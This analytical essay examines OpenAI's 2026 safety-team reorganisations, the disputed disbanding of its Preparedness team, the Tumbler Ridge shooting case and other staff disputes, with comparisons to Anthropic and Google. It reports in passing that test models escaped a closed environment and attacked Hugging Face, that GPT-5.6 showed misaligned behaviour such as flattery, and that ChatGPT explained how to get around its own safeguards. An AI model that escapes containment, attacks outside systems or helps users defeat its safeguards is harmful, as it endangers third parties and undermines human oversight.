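The July 2026 merger is the most relevant of OpenAI's reorganisations because it put a range of safety teams under an alignment researcher. Zeff, who broke the story in Wired, saw a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, then vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would temporarily replace him and report to Glaese.

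Chen gave two reasons. OpenAI was training models at a much faster pace and releasing them more often, which left it with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The reasoning is sound for faults that come from training. When a model has learned to flatter people or misread permissions, a reviewer who first sees it a week before launch can recommend a delay or a patch, but the fault has to be fixed in training. OpenAI had a current example in GPT-5.6, released the same week, which the company said showed more worrying misaligned behaviour than earlier models. Shorter release cycles make faults found late harder to fix, because there is less time to retrain.

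Critics cited by The Next Web argued that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Their concern applies more to deciding whether to release a model than to improving it. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, so a month's delay would hurt her in one role as much as it helped her in the other. A safety chief outside research can object loudly but still learn about a problem too late. Chen's memo doesn't specify who decides if Jain wants to delay a launch and Glaese doesn't.

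It is also unclear how many of the trust-and-safety staff were included in the merger. Zeff refers to OpenAI's "safety teams" but does not mention investigators, support analysts or the people who answer user reports. The reasons Chen gave concern training and release schedules, and do not mention fraud or child exploitation. If the enforcement staff stayed in Support or elsewhere, the merger joined alignment with evaluations and safeguards and left trust and safety largely where it was. It would then test whether safety researchers should work alongside model developers, but not whether they should work alongside moderators.

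Several leaders left OpenAI at about this time. Heidecke and Achiam both left, Achiam after nine years at the company, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* also lists Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. The chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer left too, so the departures were not limited to safety staff. One source told Axios that the departures as a whole were a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

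Heidecke left after the reorganisation, whereas the 2024 resignations came before the team was disbanded. He could have lost an argument about the merger, but he could equally have decided to leave for some other reason and Chen planned around it. Gizmodo compared the job to playing drums in Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers, but conceded that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

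### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, including through cyberattacks and biological weapons. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI had just disclosed that models being tested had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and tools.

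According to Constantin's summary of the newspaper's account in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the work continued under senior staff in existing teams, who took responsibility for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin objected that no single team had the whole picture any longer. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explaining that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One of the Financial Times' sources described "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball".

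An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team, and said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget accepted the correction and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). The only change, as it understood it, was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Constantin added the denial to her article, admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. All these articles rely on the Financial Times for the claim that the team was disbanded, so they don't confirm it independently.

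The newspaper and OpenAI agree that different leaders handle different dangers and that the team no longer has a head of its own. The newspaper calls this disbanding the team, while OpenAI calls it a team whose leaders report to Jain. An outsider could settle the dispute by learning whether these leaders still share a budget and meet to compare risks, and whether anyone below Jain is responsible for all the risks.

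OpenAI had described something similar more than a year earlier. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of preparedness and become an intern on a healthcare project. A spokesperson said at the time that preparedness work was distributed across several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Yet OpenAI had a head of preparedness in July 2026, hired earlier that year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, and Kolter had listed a preparedness team in his testimony. Either OpenAI had rebuilt the team, or it uses "team" loosely to include people in several places.

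The team's leadership has been unstable. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023, and Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research role in July 2024. Candela led the team for less than a year and Scandinaro for only months. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. This is one anonymous opinion, but if it is even partly right, the influence of the team's head mattered more than whether a named team existed.

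Obsolete also quotes a former employee who found safety procedures "very siloed" and could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had followed through, or who was working on it. OpenAI responded in 2025 by consolidating governance in a Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose chair would serve for one year. Such a committee can connect scattered teams without merging them if people know it exists and the company says who sits on it. OpenAI published the group's duties but not its members. Agarwal, the group's chair in 2025, was among those who left in July 2026.

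### What OpenAI did next

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed some of its own development work, which critics of the merger had feared it would be less able to do. It had concluded that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. A significant number of research projects on Astra and cybersecurity were also delayed until they could meet a stricter security standard.

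OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. It said it would add stronger monitoring, introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, and use more computing power to understand how its systems reason and act. Chen had said the merger was meant to bring in safeguards earlier.

Crediting the merger for the pause would be rash, because a company whose models have broken into another company's systems has strong reason to pause, whoever its head of safety reports to. OpenAI said the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, but it hasn't disclosed who asked for the pause or whether anyone resisted. The episode does rule out the strongest version of the critics' claim, that safety staff inside a research organisation can't stop anything.

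The breach is equally poor evidence against the merger. It happened within weeks of the change in reporting lines, so OpenAI must have set up most of the training and testing beforehand. Axios, citing Wired, did describe the alignment teams for the most powerful models as being in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the escapes came to light. Reorganising causes problems, since people may not know whom to call for a few weeks, but a split would cause these problems as much as a merger.

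### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic keeps trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers in separate departments. Jacob Klein leads threat intelligence in Safeguards, and Leike leads an alignment team. The research team that works on monitoring links the departments, as do shared publications such as the Claude Opus 4 system card.

Judging by job titles, trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers are further apart at Google. Alignment engineers and the scientists who train Gemini models to respond safely work at Google DeepMind, while the analysts who investigate abuse of generative AI work in Google's trust-and-safety organisation. The analysts therefore have colleagues who have handled abuse on other products, but they may be further from the people who can change a model. Job titles can't show how often the two groups talk to each other.

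In the two best-documented delays of 2026, OpenAI took 83 days to report the Medicare breach and Anthropic took 81 days to report the Philadelphia tip, although the companies arranged their teams differently. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of structure, because two delays are a tiny sample and the Medicare breach was much more serious.

The table sets out the main arrangements. "Not known" means that no public explanation or outcome is available.

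| Company and date | Structure | Stated reason | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Murati manages trust and safety; Superalignment is separate | Willner's departure, pending a new lead | OpenAI gives up the search by December |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness replace the trust-and-safety division | Separate teams for deployment, superhuman AI and risk assessment | Model policy and investigations are in separate teams by 2026 |
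| OpenAI, May 2024 | Superalignment's remaining staff join wider research | To stop keeping them apart from other researchers | Kokotajlo estimates in August that nearly half of AGI safety staff have left |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Mission Alignment's seven staff join other teams | Routine reorganisation | Achiam leaves in July |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Safety teams report to Glaese, the head of alignment; the place of abuse investigators is unclear | Better coordination and an earlier role in decisions | Heidecke leaves; OpenAI pauses some training in August |
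| OpenAI, end of July 2026 | Preparedness leaders for each subject report to Jain | Deeper integration | The Financial Times says OpenAI disbanded the team; OpenAI denies it |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Safeguards and alignment are separate, with joint work on monitoring | Not known | 81 days to report the Philadelphia tip |
| Google, 2026 | Alignment is in Google DeepMind, abuse analysis in Google's trust-and-safety organisation | Not known | Not known |

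## What happens when either group objects to a company decision

The power of safety employees is clearest when an executive disagrees with them. Only a few such disagreements have become public, nearly all of them at OpenAI. The objectors lost most of these, but the public cases may be unrepresentative, since employees who privately talk a manager out of a bad idea have no reason to object publicly.

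### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young Canadian, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

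OpenAI did not contact them. Its test was whether the user posed a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and a spokeswoman later said that the activity had not met it. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Six of the eight victims were children.

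The published accounts don't say which teams the dozen employees belonged to. Some were probably investigators, but lawyers, policy specialists and managers may also have taken part. It is also unclear who decided. The Decoder attributes the decision to management, but *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the staff who debated the matter decided against alerting the authorities. Both rely on the Wall Street Journal. The case is therefore good evidence that employees disagreed, but weaker evidence that executives overruled trust-and-safety staff.

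Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI. She said the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June, but would now refer the same account to police under its revised criteria. She disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. The company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

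O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would have been before the shooting. If the new criteria were in use by then, the company could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence. She doesn't mention any such review, though an employee who had lost the argument in June would have had good reason to ask for one.

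Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) pointed out that Altman did not acknowledge that some employees had recommended a report. OpenAI has since announced changes to ChatGPT, which, according to Rijo, will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even if they show no violent intent.

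Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and people who were present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, then overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it at first hand.

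Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision or that investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon also denied that politics or public relations had played any part, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the court in California to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that British Columbia's courts are better placed to hear them. Eby supports the plaintiffs, and his government has sued too. He accuses the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). On 3 December a judge refused OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's conversations secret and ordered their release on 8 December, apart from the passages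 on weapons and explosives. The conversations may show how alarming the account looked in June 2025, but the court would need internal messages or testimony to learn who overruled whom.

### Researchers who objected

Leike objected by resigning from OpenAI in May 2024. Just afterwards, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He wanted much more effort to go into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generation of models. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His complaint about "shiny products" came from the same statement. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

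Leike's statement is evidence of a long argument about resources, and the later report that Superalignment received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power supports it. He did not name a launch that he had tried to stop. The statement embarrassed OpenAI, but there is no sign that it got his former colleagues more computing power, and the company dissolved their team.

The October 2026 dispute was more personal. OpenAI dismissed two alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a program manager on the safety team, Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

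*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives each person's account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that she had been helping with recruitment and had permission, and that the IT department never removed her access when she asked it to. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still check what the models are doing and why. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says he believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

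OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It has not published the details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

Korbak's account and the company's could both be true, since he may have told METR something in good faith that OpenAI regarded as secret. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he was working on it, so the rule may have been unclear when he acted. To judge this, an outsider would need to know what he shared and what the written policy was on that day. Wang's case seems to depend on narrower facts. She concedes that she opened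 a sensitive email, but says she did it by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three addressed their letter to the board's safety committee and two other oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside it, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals. If employees can't tell which conversations with an auditor could get them fired, the cautious ones will say less, and the audit will be worse.

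### The argument over adult content

A dispute at OpenAI over a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT comes closer to trust and safety, because the plan's critics included Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy. In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would get an adult mode. He had not told his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

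OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company told her it was for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". TechSpot reports the company's position that the decision had nothing to do with any issues she might have raised. The timing makes people suspicious, but no public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

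Opposition to adult mode continued without her. OpenAI's chosen wellbeing advisers opposed it unanimously, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company's age-estimation system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, which could have given access to about 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material depicted illegal acts, which were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web (2026).

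In March 2026 OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* attributes the decision to concerns among employees and investors. This dispute is unusual because the objectors got most of what they wanted. It helped that investors shared their concerns, since investors can put pressure on a chief executive that a policy team can't. The product also didn't work reliably, which made it easier to postpone.

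### What each group can do

The table compares the means of objection open to each group.

| Means | Trust-and-safety staff | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Escalate a case and recommend action | Present test results, or write to a safety committee |
| Legal duties | Strong for child abuse material, weak for threats of violence | Few that turn on a research finding |
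| Going public | Difficult, because the evidence is a user's private conversation | Papers, petitions and open letters, within limits on company secrets |
| Outside allies | Police, child protection bodies and regulators | Auditors such as METR, and researchers elsewhere |
| Leaving | Fewer rival employers | Rival laboratories compete for them |

Trust-and-safety staff are in the strongest position when the law already requires what they are asking for. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Software presumably finds much of this material, but an investigator who finds some doesn't need to persuade an executive to report it. OpenAI uses its own criteria to decide which threats of violence to refer to police, and it made about 200 such referrals in the third quarter, or about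 two a day. As of April 2026, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. Eby has called for a national threshold.

When the law doesn't require a report, an investigator depends on the company's procedure. OpenAI says a trained reviewer assesses each flagged conversation and can dismiss or escalate it. Investigators examine a small share of cases in more depth, using structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if the risk is imminent and credible. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no appeal for a reviewer who thinks a case should have gone to the police. Such a reviewer might be able to use the internal process for reporting safety problems that the company began in September.

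Going public would have been very hard in June 2025. To prevent a crime that might never happen, an employee would have had to expose the private messages of someone who had not yet attacked anyone. Going public might also have been illegal. The US Stored Communications Act prohibits the disclosure of users' electronic communications, and in December 2026 OpenAI was still arguing that the act covered ChatGPT. The judge found that the company had failed to show this, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

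Researchers can often describe a dangerous result without exposing anybody. They can also find support outside their own department. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. Only about 200 people work on safety there, so at least about half of the signatories must have come from elsewhere in the company. But researchers can't always speak freely either, because the most worrying results often concern unreleased models, which the company treats as secret.

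Offers from rivals give researchers another advantage. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and a manager who knows that researchers can leave for a rival has a reason to compromise early. Investigators have fewer comparable employers, but they can still speak out after leaving. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that identifies AI risks, told Bond that nobody examines AI companies' safety systems except those who profit from them. When someone in either group leaves, though, the company makes its next decision without a person who cared enough to object.

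Researchers therefore seem to have more ways to make a decision hurt the company, while trust-and-safety staff have more power in the one area where the law requires a report. There is no good evidence that, in any of these disputes, either group alone forced executives to do something they had refused to do.

### One boss or two

A joint team might be harder to overrule, because its head would speak for more people and executives could not play one group off against the other. But executives would then have only one person to persuade or replace.

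Merging the two teams would leave one head, instead of two, to object to risky decisions. As a rough calculation, if two heads each object to 30% of these decisions, independently of each other, at least one of them will object to 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). A single head with the same judgement would object to 30%, so that person's objections would have to succeed 1.7 times as often to stop as many bad decisions. The advantage of two heads is smaller if they tend to notice the same problems, or if one of them never hears about the decision. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no alignment researcher heard about the Tumbler Ridge account before the shooting.

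The October dismissals give some support to the worry about a single boss. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. By then the safety teams reported through one chain of command, and the three appealed to the oversight committees only after they had lost their jobs. A second safety executive outside that chain might have defended them, or might have looked at the evidence and agreed with the head of safety.

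Tumbler Ridge is harder to use as evidence for either side. If Kwon's description is right, one executive was in charge of both the investigators and the lawyers, and could have settled any disagreement between them before Altman heard of it. It is not publicly known whether that happened. Moving the investigators into a research department would have put them under someone who worried less about lawsuits than Kwon did and more about release dates. It is hard to say whether that would have made a call to the police more likely.

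The adult mode dispute shows the benefit of combining moral and technical objections. An executive can dismiss a moral objection as prudishness and a technical fault as something engineers will soon fix. Advisers who say that a feature will hurt people are harder to dismiss when engineers also report that they can't control it. The objectors in this case had no common boss, but a joint team might bring such evidence together more often.

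It might have done so with the Tumbler Ridge account. The judge described ChatGPT's replies to the attacker as a central issue in the lawsuits, and Mother Jones has reported that the chatbot explained how to get around its own safeguards. If the replies in June 2025 were that bad, a researcher reading them with an investigator could have told managers that the user was dangerous and that the model was failing too.

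Even then, the employees who wanted to call the police would have been arguing against a written test as well as against their managers. A more powerful boss might have won them an exception. Authority over the test, or a law like the one on child abuse material, would have helped them in every similar case, but the company would also have sent the police to some people who were only writing fiction.
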